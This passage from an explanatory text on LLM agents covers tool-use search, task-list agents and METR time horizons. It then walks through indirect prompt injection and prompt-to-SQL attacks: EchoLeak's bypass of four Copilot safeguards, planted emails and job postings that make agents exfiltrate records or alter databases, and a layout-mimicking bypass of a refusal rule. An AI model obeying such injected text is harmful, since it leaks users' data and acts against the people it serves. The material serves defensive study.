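| ReAct | 37.8% | 40.6% | 27.6% | 35.3% |
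| ReAct, repeated at equal cost | 49.4% | 49.4% | 34.6% | 44.5% |
| Depth-first search | 58.0% | 70.6% | 62.8% | 63.8% |

Repeated attempts helped, but the search did much better at the same cost, especially when a request involved several tools. ChatGPT also judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and human judges agreed with it 87.1% of the time. In the main comparison, the search raised GPT-4's success rate from 57.2% to 71.1%. It raised the rate from 29.0% to 66.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model that Qin and colleagues trained on the successful sequences.

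Abandoning a branch doesn't undo the calls already made on it. The search returns to an earlier point in the sequence of calls, but any changes those calls made to the environment remain. This is an inference from how the search works, not one of the paper's findings. It is harmless if the calls only fetched a weather report. But suppose the office assistant sends a reply, discovers that it used the wrong invoice and abandons the branch. The customer already has the first reply, and the next branch will send another.

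### Agents that write their own task lists

In the spring of 2023, two programs, BabyAGI and Auto-GPT, applied these ideas to much broader goals by having GPT-4 write its own list of tasks and work through it. Fortune (2023) reported that BabyAGI's creator, the investor Yohei Nakajima, began with the idea of a company run entirely by GPT-4. He modelled the program on his own routine, which he described in Fast Company Middle East as starting with the first item on his list, adding tasks during the day and reordering them at night.

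BabyAGI does the same in a loop. Belcic and Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?* divides this loop into task creation, execution and prioritization. The model responds to the first task on the list, and its response leads to new tasks. The program then reorders the list and starts again. It keeps earlier results in a vector database, which stores each text alongside a series of numbers that represent its meaning. This allows the program to find the results most relevant to the next task and add them to the context. The agent therefore has a memory larger than its context, but misleading text from one task can also reappear in a much later one.

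Nakajima's original version did not execute its responses, according to Fortune. If a task was to contact a supplier, the program could write a message and move on without sending it. But Auto-GPT could use the internet and APIs with little human input. It could also run code that the model had written, and researchers later found a serious flaw in this feature.

Nakajima's design did not yet include safety controls. *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, the 2023 article that presented it, lists a "security/safety agent" among possible improvements. GPT-4 wrote the article from the program's code.

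A loop in which each result can create more tasks may never end, and every round costs money. The software company DemandSphere, which tried BabyAGI early on, told readers to set usage limits with OpenAI and control their database costs. It still thought building the program was a worthwhile way for readers to learn how to apply the approach to their own tools.

Later measurements indicate that such an agent could finish only short tasks and was far from able to run a company. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. For the GPT-4 of March 2023, METR's estimate is about four minutes on tasks that are mostly software work, or 37 seconds at a success rate of 80%.

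### How errors add up

Long chains are more likely to fail because each step can introduce an error. If every step succeeds independently with probability *p* and a single error ruins the task, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, a 20-step chain succeeds about 36% of the time.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
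| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent never repairs an error. Both assumptions fail when an agent uses an error message to correct the call and try again, because its next step depends on the failure, and the failure no longer ruins the task. Suppose the agent notices 80% of its errors and gets one retry, which also works 95% of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 98.8%, and the 20-step chain succeeds about 79% of the time instead of 36%.

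An agent can recover from an error only if the error is visible to it. A customer number with two digits swapped, for example, produces no error message. Even a visible error can make things worse, as when ReAct repeated the same failed step.

The calculation is also inaccurate when tasks differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks are easy and have a 100% success rate per step, and the other half have a 90% rate, the average per-step rate is still 95%. But over 20 steps, the easy tasks always succeed and the hard ones succeed 12% of the time, so the overall success rate is 56%.

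Real results don't follow the simple formula closely. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. If the longer tasks require more steps, a constant chance of error at each step would make them much more difficult. Difficulty did rise steadily with length for tasks longer than 30 minutes.

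METR's February 2026 estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also depart from the formula. The model's time horizon was 14 hours and 30 minutes at 50% success, but only 1 hour and 3 minutes at 80%. A constant error rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 4 hours and 40 minutes. An agent that completes half of the jobs that take a person two working days may therefore still fail one in five of the jobs that take an hour.

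### How long a chain agents complete in 2026

Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in February 2026 was more than 200 times that of GPT-4 in March 2023. The horizons are measured in human working time, and an agent's running time and number of calls can be very different. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

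The exact lengths of the horizons are uncertain because few people have done the longest tasks under test conditions. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time was much more certain, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

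How far these results apply to ordinary work is also disputed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Work inside a company is messier than a test with checkable answers, and its success is harder to define. Consistent with this, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

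### What people build in practice

Many workflows in use give the model much less freedom than these agents have. On automation platforms such as n8n, a person draws the workflow as a diagram of connected steps, and a model handles some of them. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public n8n workflows that include a language model. The three most common main uses were writing text (31%), extracting information (18%), and planning and acting as an agent (17%).

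Only 23% of the workflows run in a straight line. Most of the others branch, loop or consist of several separate parts. Ordinary program logic usually prepares the models' input and routes their output.

Few of the workflows are designed to handle a bad model output. Tang and colleagues found some form of error handling in 1,829 workflows, but could trace it to a model's output in only 684, or 11% of all the workflows they studied. Most of the error handling consisted of simple settings, such as retrying or continuing after an error. These settings respond to a step that fails, so they wouldn't catch a well-formed output with the wrong contents.

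The study also traced the steps between a model's output and an action in an outside service, such as sending a message or updating a database.

| Path from model to outside action | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Passes through program logic, such as a condition or a parser | 41.8% |
| Direct, with no check in between | 26.5% |
| Passes through human approval | 2.8% |
| No path to an outside action found | 22.7% |
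| Could not be traced | 6.2% |

The largest group may be less safe than it sounds, because a step counts as program logic even if it only converts the model's output into another format without checking whether the action makes sense. In one workflow for tracking invoices, Claude extracts the amounts from scanned documents. Program code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database. Ambiguous cases go to a person, but no automatic step compares the extracted amounts with the original document.

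The figures describe the designs of public templates, many of which may be examples or tutorials. Companies' private workflows may include more checks. The count of human approvals may also be too low, because it covers only explicit approval steps. One template in the collection closely resembles the office assistant. It checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes, sorts the new messages and saves replies as drafts, so a person still decides whether to send them.

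## How text in a tool's result can take over the workflow

Nobody reviews the office assistant's replies before they go out, and anyone who knows the company's email address can put text in its model's context. The model chooses its next call from everything in that context, so an attacker can take over the workflow by sending an email that the assistant will read while it works on something else. The attacker doesn't need a password or a flaw in the mail server.

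### Why instructions and data get mixed up

A person reading the context could see that the employee's request has authority and that the email is only material to work with, but the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Runtimes can put labels around tool results, but the labels are tokens too, and at best the model has learned in training to give the labeled text less weight. That tendency is less consistent than a schema check, which gives the same answer every time.

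Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the database runs part of the input as if the programmer had written it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, but a language model has no separate channel for the input. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that checking the input's format doesn't help much either, because ordinary language has no fixed structure to check.

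Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which someone gets a model to break its safety rules, for instance to explain how to make a weapon. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) call a prompt injection indirect when the instructions arrive in outside material, such as an email or a web page. In that case, the user is usually the victim. Willison worries that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking will dismiss it as merely a source of embarrassing answers.

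An agent can't ignore what its tools return. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't supply her account number. The agent looks it up, and the result determines where the money goes, as it should. If a tool result instead makes the agent pay Mallory, outside text has changed a decision that belonged to the user. Ahad and colleagues also examined 29 sensitive actions from harmless benchmark tasks. When the user had supplied the necessary value, the user's request influenced the action more than outside text did in 75% of cases. When the agent had to look the value up, this was true in only 16.7% of cases. Strong influence from outside text is therefore normal and doesn't by itself indicate an attack.

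Whether an agent should follow an instruction in a document depends on what the user asked for, so the wording alone can't settle it. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, consider a document with a line about sending the finished report to a certain address. The line is part of the material if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

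### The first demonstrations

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described an attacker who plants text where an application will fetch it, such as on a web page, in a public code repository or in the victim's inbox. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model, but this attacker never uses the application. The attacker can hide the text in a page's source code or in an image, so people may never see it. A short passage can also direct the model to a longer one elsewhere.

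The researchers tested the idea on three kinds of application. They built a chat assistant on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, opening web pages, handling email, reading an address book and storing notes. The tools returned prepared content and could not reach real systems. The researchers also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. They used Bing Chat in the sidebar of the Edge browser, where it could read the open page, and put their instructions in invisible comments on test pages. These pages were local, so no other user could come across the instructions.

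| Harm | What the researchers demonstrated | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | The chatbot draws out a user's real name and puts it in a link | Own assistant, Bing Chat |
| Fraud | The chatbot announces a prize and asks the user to verify an account | Bing Chat |
| Malware | The chatbot recommends links to malicious pages | Bing Chat |
| Spreading by email | The assistant forwards the hostile message to people in the address book | Own assistant |
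| Remote control | The model fetches new instructions from the attacker's server | Own assistant |
| Persistence | The model saves the instructions as a note and follows them in a later session | Own assistant |
| False information | The chatbot gives wrong summaries or politically slanted answers | Bing Chat |
| Manipulated code | A comment in a software package changes the suggested code | GitHub Copilot |

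The planted text could be vague. In the test that drew out a user's name, it gave the goal and told Bing Chat to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but it did not suggest a topic or method. In one session, Bing Chat asked about the user's plans for the next day, learned that the user was a journalist and asked whether they wrote under their real name. It then offered a link to an exclusive online community, with the user's name scrambled inside the address. Bing Chat ended conversations when users typed known jailbreak texts, but not when similar texts came from a web page.

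These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed. The attack on Copilot depended heavily on the surrounding code and worked much worse in larger programs.

### The attack on the office assistant

The employee again asks the assistant to find out whether the customer who emailed that morning has an unpaid invoice, and to reply. This time, an attacker has also emailed that morning. The message looks like an ordinary enquiry, but in one passage the attacker writes that the office routinely sends customer records to an outside address.

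| Step | Call | Result | Why nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the mailbox for this morning's messages | The customer's email and the attacker's | The task requires it |
| 2 | Query the database for customer records | Names, addresses and balances | The call is well formed and the credential is valid |
| 3 | Send an email to the attacker's address | Confirmation | The tool accepts any recipient |
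| 4 | Look up the real customer's unpaid invoices | One invoice | The task requires it |
| 5 | Send the reply to the customer | Confirmation | The task requires it |

The attack succeeds or fails between steps 1 and 2. Without the attacker's email, the model would go straight to step 4. The email adds a second set of instructions to the context, and the model may write the attacker's call first. Once that call has run, the context contains both the records and the address, so step 3 needs no further input from the attacker. The employee sees a finished task and a correct reply to the customer.

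How much data the attacker gets depends on the tools. The function `find_invoices` takes one customer number, so the model would have to call it once for every customer. A tool that accepts any database query could return the whole list in a single call. The n8n template that saves replies as drafts would interrupt the attack at step 3 if the person reviewing the drafts notices the strange recipient.

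Hostile text can take over a workflow without containing a command, by giving the agent a false reason to do something within its job. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles refunds for a shop. In a normal run, it issued two refunds and flagged another order as already refunded. In the attacked run, the response to the first refund included a note claiming that the earlier refund had never reached the customer. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, which matched, then issued a third refund of $3,612.59 and listed it in its final report.

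Liu and colleagues collected 479 confirmed attacks of this multi-step kind on two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They tailored each attack to a task after studying a complete normal run. They kept only attacks that worked, so the collection shows that current agents are vulnerable but gives no success rate.

### How data leaves through links and images

Removing the email tool would prevent step 3, but the data could still leave in other ways. A web address can include extra text after the name of the page, and the server that receives the request can record it. If the model writes an address on the attacker's server with a customer's details at the end, the attacker's server receives those details when a tool fetches the page or a user clicks the link. If the address belongs to an image, the chat window may load it without a tool call or a click. A call that changes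 nothing in the company's systems can therefore still give data away, as search queries can.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats, had this weakness. It could not send email by itself, but in January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract confidential data by sending a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked.

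The employee never had to open the email. When they later asked Copilot an ordinary question, its search would retrieve the hostile email along with internal documents. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote one long email with sections on many common office topics. Its instructions led the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and add it to the address of an image, which the chat window then loaded. The attack got past four safeguards.

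| Safeguard | Purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for injected instructions | Block hostile text before the model reads it | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Filter for outside links | Remove links that could carry data | The filter missed an alternative way of writing links and images |
| List of approved image sources | Stop the browser from contacting unknown servers | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses |
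| References to sources | Show the user where an answer came from | The email contained an instruction not to mention it |

The filter and the list of approved sources are ordinary software, and they failed for reasons unrelated to how the model interprets language. Better engineering could fix both but could not guarantee that the model would ignore the email. Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May 2025, before the details became public on June 11, and reported no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

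Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known attacker-ready prompt injection that could take data from a working product, but this is true only in a narrow sense. On the day the details became public, Willison (2025) called it an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. His list of earlier cases begins with ChatGPT in April 2023 and includes Google Bard, Amazon Q and Slack. EchoLeak lacked the restrictions that Ravia describes in previous attacks, which either required the user to point the chatbot to a malicious source or severely limited what data could leave.

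### Three conditions for data theft

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker can influence, and can communicate with the outside world.

| System | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | None | Web pages | Search queries |
| Office assistant | Mailbox and customer database | Email from strangers | Email tool |
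| Microsoft 365 Copilot before the fix | Email, files and chats | Email from outside | Images in the chat window |
| GitHub's official MCP server | Private code repositories | Problem reports that anyone can file | Proposed code changes |

Vendors have usually responded by blocking the channels through which injected instructions could leak data. This is harder when users assemble their own agents. MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and no vendor is responsible for the whole. As the GitHub example shows, even one tool can meet all three conditions.

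The conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants the agent to delete records or pay the wrong person needs a tool that can do so and a way to get text into the context. An agent without access to private data can still do this damage.

### How often attacks succeeded in 2024

Two benchmarks from 2024 measured the danger for the models of that time. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) paired each of 17 ordinary requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, making 1,054 test cases. Each request uses a tool that returns text an outsider could have written, and each instruction targets a different tool. Thirty of the instructions were meant to cause direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door. The other 32 were meant to steal private data and email it to the attacker.

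Each test begins after the first tool has run. The model receives the request and the tampered result, and the attack's success depends on what the model calls next. Data theft succeeds only if the model both fetches the data and sends it. A reinforced version of the test adds a stock command to disregard earlier instructions.

| Model | Attack success rate | With the stock phrase |
|---|---|---|
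| Llama 2 70B, with a ReAct prompt | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4, with a ReAct prompt | 23.6% | 47.0% |
| Claude 2, with a ReAct prompt | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned to call tools | 6.6% | 7.1% |

The stock phrase doubled the rate for GPT-4 with a ReAct prompt but lowered it for Claude 2, perhaps because such a familiar phrase makes an attack easier to recognise. In the theft cases without the phrase, GPT-4 with a ReAct prompt fetched the private data 32.7% of the time. When it did, it sent the data to the attacker 97.7% of the time. If the office assistant behaved the same way, nearly all failed attacks would fail before step 2.

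These rates leave out invalid outputs, such as those in the wrong format. InjecAgent also doesn't measure whether the agent completes the user's task, so a model that ignored every tool result would appear perfectly secure.

In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured both. Their agents work through whole tasks in simulated versions of an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The benchmark has 74 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 attack cases. A program then checks the state of the environment, for instance whether an email went out. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because the injected text might influence it too.

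| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

A task completed under attack counts only if the agent did nothing for the attacker. The weakest models were among the hardest to exploit, partly because they often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Command R+'s attack success rate of 1.0% is therefore not evidence of good security. Claude 3 Opus's result is more encouraging because it completed almost as many tasks as GPT-4o but carried out less than a quarter as many attacks.

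Attack success rates against GPT-4o also varied widely around the average. In the Slack environment, where attackers controlled much of the text the tools returned, 92% of attacks succeeded. One travel attack never worked. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal data, and the agent often did only one of the two.

Wording mattered even more. Three simple or older wordings succeeded in less than 6% of cases, while the researchers' own message, which posed as an urgent note from the user, succeeded in 47.7%. Choosing the best of the four for each case raised the rate to about 58%. Addressing the user and model by their correct names added only about two percentage points, but using the wrong names halved the success rate, so the office assistant's attacker would do better to leave names out than to guess.

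### Results for newer models

Researchers still use AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 combinations of task and attack, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports tests of 13 models from six providers on the benchmark. AI companies now also publish their own results.

The success rate of these attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card (the document that describes a model's tests), reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With up to 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

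If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would reach 79% after eight attempts. The actual rate was no higher after 200 attempts, which suggests that some test scenarios were easy to break and others very hard. An attacker facing one of the hard ones would gain little from trying again in the same way.

Later models resisted these attacks better. Anthropic reports a clear improvement from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. The Decoder, citing the system card for Claude Opus 5, reports that no attack on that model succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5.

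These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 47.7%, because the tests use different tasks, attacks and numbers of attempts. Still, the best models of 2026 are clearly much harder to hijack than those of 2024. But OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be solved, according to The Decoder, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes it as something Google has to keep working on.

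### From a benchmark rate to a real risk

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works once the agent has read the hostile text, given the tools, wording and number of attempts used in the test. A company's risk also depends on how often its agent reads such text and what the agent can do.

If a single hostile email has a 2% chance of hijacking the office assistant and ten such emails arrive in a year, the company can expect 0.2 successful attacks that year, or one every five years. An attacker who sends 100 different emails has an 87% chance of at least one success, assuming that the attempts are independent. The chance would be lower if some attempts fail for the same reason, as they seem to have done with Opus 4.6. Even so, a low success rate per email may offer little protection against a persistent attacker. The harm from a successful attack may also vary between agents.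 Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

Benchmarks also cover only some kinds of attack. Chang and colleagues describe prompt injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. The dimensions include whether the text comes from a trusted source, whether the attacker splits it across several documents, whether it waits for a condition, and whether it changes the agent's memory. The researchers found that 13% of all possible pairs of categories from different dimensions appeared in none of nine existing benchmarks. When they modified 40 office cases from AgentDojo, some of the new versions succeeded where the originals had failed, which adding more cases of the original kind would not have revealed.

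Testing the model also doesn't cover flaws in the software around it. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could take control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the assistant waited for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks, but did not check that the click came from a person. A malicious extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attack didn't require hidden instructions to the model, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it.

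### Attacks outside the laboratory

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. A program first looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, but mostly found articles about the subject. Google then used its Gemini model to check whether the suspicious text belonged to the page's subject, and people reviewed the results.

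Many of the real cases were harmless. Some website owners added hidden text to change an assistant's tone as a joke, and others to add useful context to summaries. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some sites tried to keep AI agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and several would have deleted files on the user's computer. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and Google did not find significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. But malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

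Google acknowledges that the archive it searched leaves out most social media and that looking for known phrases misses unusual wording. Such a search would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which was written as if to a human colleague. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that, in the same week, the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of attacks on live web pages.

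In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one affected page per 100,000 addresses. A few templates accounted for most of the injections, and about 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. The targets included search systems, customer-support agents and software that screens job applicants.

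The researchers also ran 5,200 controlled experiments with 13 models to test whether the injections worked. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate was lower when the input kept the page's structure, which partly indicates where each piece of text came from. How a developer converts web pages for the model therefore affects how often it follows injected instructions.

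Web searches like these can't measure attacks by email, the route used in EchoLeak and against the office assistant, because private mailboxes aren't in a public archive. There are signs that organised criminals have become interested in indirect prompt injection. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they were developing tools for it to target AI agents.

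## Giving a model access to a database

The office assistant's `find_invoices` function takes a customer number and a payment status, so it can answer only one kind of question. If an employee asks which ten customers owe the most, a programmer has to write another function before the assistant can answer. In 2023, many developers let the model write the database queries instead. This lets the model answer nearly any question about the data, but anyone who can influence its output can also influence the queries.

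### SQL and ordinary SQL injection

Most business databases keep records in tables and accept commands in a language called SQL. `SELECT` reads records, `INSERT` adds them, `UPDATE` changes them, `DELETE` removes them, and `DROP TABLE` removes a whole table. This command fetches one customer's unpaid invoices:

`SELECT number, amount FROM invoices WHERE customer_id = 4417 AND status = 'unpaid'`

On an ordinary website, a programmer writes the query for a customer's invoices in advance and leaves a gap for the customer number. In an SQL injection, a visitor fills the gap with a condition that is true of every record, and the database returns everyone's invoices. The usual remedy is a prepared statement, which sends the query and the input separately.

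Prepared statements protect the values in a query but not its structure. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) points out that they are therefore not enough when a model writes the whole query. The attacker also doesn't need to know any SQL, because the model translates plain-English requests into it.

### How LangChain's database chain works

LangChain, the developers' kit from 2022, had a ready-made component called SQLDatabaseChain for giving a model access to a database. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025; first version 2023) examines version 0.0.189. In its example, a user asks a job site's chatbot for the five best-paid jobs in London.

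LangChain first fills in a template that tells the model to act as an expert in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, and to write a correct query, look at the results and answer the question. It also tells the model to limit the number of results, ask only for the columns it needs and use only columns that exist. After these rules, the template contains a four-field layout, the database's schema (here a list of its tables and columns) and the user's question.

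| Field | Who fills it in | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The user | The five best-paid jobs in London |
| SQLQuery | The model, in its first output | A query that picks jobs in London, sorts them by salary and stops after five |
| SQLResult | The runtime | Five rows, from a product manager at 120,000 to a frontend developer at 80,000 |
| Answer | The model, in its second output | The same five jobs as a list in English |

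The model's input ends with the question, so the most likely continuation is the rest of the layout. To keep the model from inventing the query result, LangChain makes "SQLResult" a stop word, which ends the output as soon as the model begins that field. The runtime then extracts the query, runs it on the database and adds the result to the text. It calls the model again with the full text, and the model writes the answer.

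The chain runs one query per question. LangChain also had an SQL agent, which could run several. It followed the ReAct pattern, so it might list the tables, query one, read the result and then write another query. This suits harder questions, but text in one result can affect the next query, whereas in the chain it can affect only the answer.

Neither version checks whether the query fits the question before running it. The example program also logs in to the database as "postgres", an account that has unlimited permissions by default.

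### Seven attacks on a job site

Pedro and colleagues then attacked their own job site. Its database had a table of users, with their email addresses and phone numbers, and a table of job postings. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, and its database connection allowed any command on any table. They tried each attack 30 times against the chain and the agent, except where it didn't apply.

| Attack | Where the attacker's text goes | Success, chain | Success, agent |
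|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the table of users | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Change another user's phone number | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| List the whole table of users | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the table despite a rule against changes | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's email address despite a privacy rule | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Make the chatbot tell other users that there are no jobs | Job description | 100% | 60% |
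| Change another user's email address during someone else's question | Job description | Not applicable | 100% |

LangChain's template contained no rule against harmful queries, so in the first three attacks the attacker asked for a harmful query directly and the model wrote the SQL.

For the fourth attack, the researchers added a rule to the template that allowed only `SELECT` queries and told the model to write "REFUSE" for anything else. The rule worked against a blunt request to ignore it but failed when the attacker's message imitated the template's layout. The message contained a request to delete the table, a made-up record of the chatbot doing so, and the same request again. The model continued the pattern and wrote the query, which this time ran on the real database.

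The fifth attack targeted a privacy rule. LangChain put the logged-in user's number into the template, with an instruction to return only that user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for records that belonged to both users at once, and no such record exists. But when user 1 claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the condition and returned the address. The site had identified the user at login but relied on the model to enforce the rule.

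### Asking for a query and planting one

In these five attacks, the attacker is the user. The site can therefore defend against them by limiting what each user's questions can reach, as long as something other than the model enforces the limit.

The other two attacks are indirect prompt injections. The attacker plants text in the database through the form for posting a job, without needing to use the chatbot. The text stays there until another user asks an ordinary question that retrieves it. In the sixth attack, that user asks for the descriptions of all jobs. In 60% of runs, the planted text made the agent answer that there were none. In the others, the agent left out the planted entry or listed it alongside the real jobs.

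The seventh attack changes the database. Text in a planted job posting imitates the agent's own notes, as if the agent had already answered the user's question. It is followed by instructions to replace a certain user's email address with the attacker's, then answer the original question again and leave out the planted posting. The agent ran the `UPDATE`, repeated its first query and returned a normal list of jobs. The attacker could then try to take over the victim's account with a password reset. The chain is immune because it can't run the second query that the attack needs.

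Limiting each user to their own rights doesn't fully solve this problem. Any action the planted text triggers uses the rights of the person who asks the question, and that person may be allowed to read or change the data. Suppose the office assistant's company lets customers edit the delivery notes on their account. A customer could plant text there that takes effect weeks later, when an employee asks about late deliveries. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), which treats prompt injection as a problem of where data may flow, gives a similar example in which an agent drops a table after reading a product description that it was only meant to summarise.

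### Results for other models and real applications

Pedro and colleagues tried the last four attacks on six more models. They adapted the wording to each model, so the results show whether an attack was possible, not how often it would succeed. They left out the first three because those work wherever the template has no rules.

| Model | Breaking the write and privacy rules | False answer | Changed email address |
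|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | No at first, yes in the later version of the study |
| PaLM 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not cleanly |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not cleanly |
| Vicuna 33B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guanaco 65B | Yes, chain only | Yes, chain only | Could not run as an agent |
| Tulu 30B | Yes, chain only | Too unreliable to test | Could not run as an agent |

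The attack changed the address with PaLM 2 and Llama 2, but the model then either revealed the attack in its answer or kept repeating the `UPDATE` without answering. The researchers attributed this to difficulty with complex instructions rather than to detection of the attack.

GPT-4 was the hardest model to manipulate, and at first it resisted one attack, the email attack. For the version published at the software-engineering conference ICSE, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) used LangChain 0.1.0 and ran each attack 20 times. The success rates for GPT-3.5 were the same, but the email attack now worked on GPT-4 too. A failed attack may therefore only mean that nobody has found the right wording yet. The attacks also worked with LlamaIndex, a similar toolkit whose code for writing SQL closely resembles LangChain's.

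The published version also tested other people's software. A search of GitHub had found 559 repositories that used LangChain's database chain and 454 that used its SQL agent. The researchers installed five open-source applications on their own machines and hired two security analysts to attack them, with up to three hours for each application. Counting each application, model and type of attack separately, the analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 cases where an attack could apply. A small model that the researchers had trained to write attacks succeeded in 9 of the 11 cases with GPT-3.5 but only 2 of the 12 with GPT-4. The stronger model therefore made automated attacks much harder, but it did not stop skilled people.

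Some applications were built in ways that ruled out a few of the attacks. Dataherald's code blocked all queries that write to the database, which prevented both attacks that change data. Na2SQL ran only one query per question, so planted text could not trigger a second.

These tests don't measure how often such attacks happen. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues acknowledge in a later article, *Words Become SQL* (2025), that public reports of customer databases lost this way are rare, perhaps because few companies disclose such losses. They point instead to official vulnerability databases, which list several flaws of this type in the frameworks.

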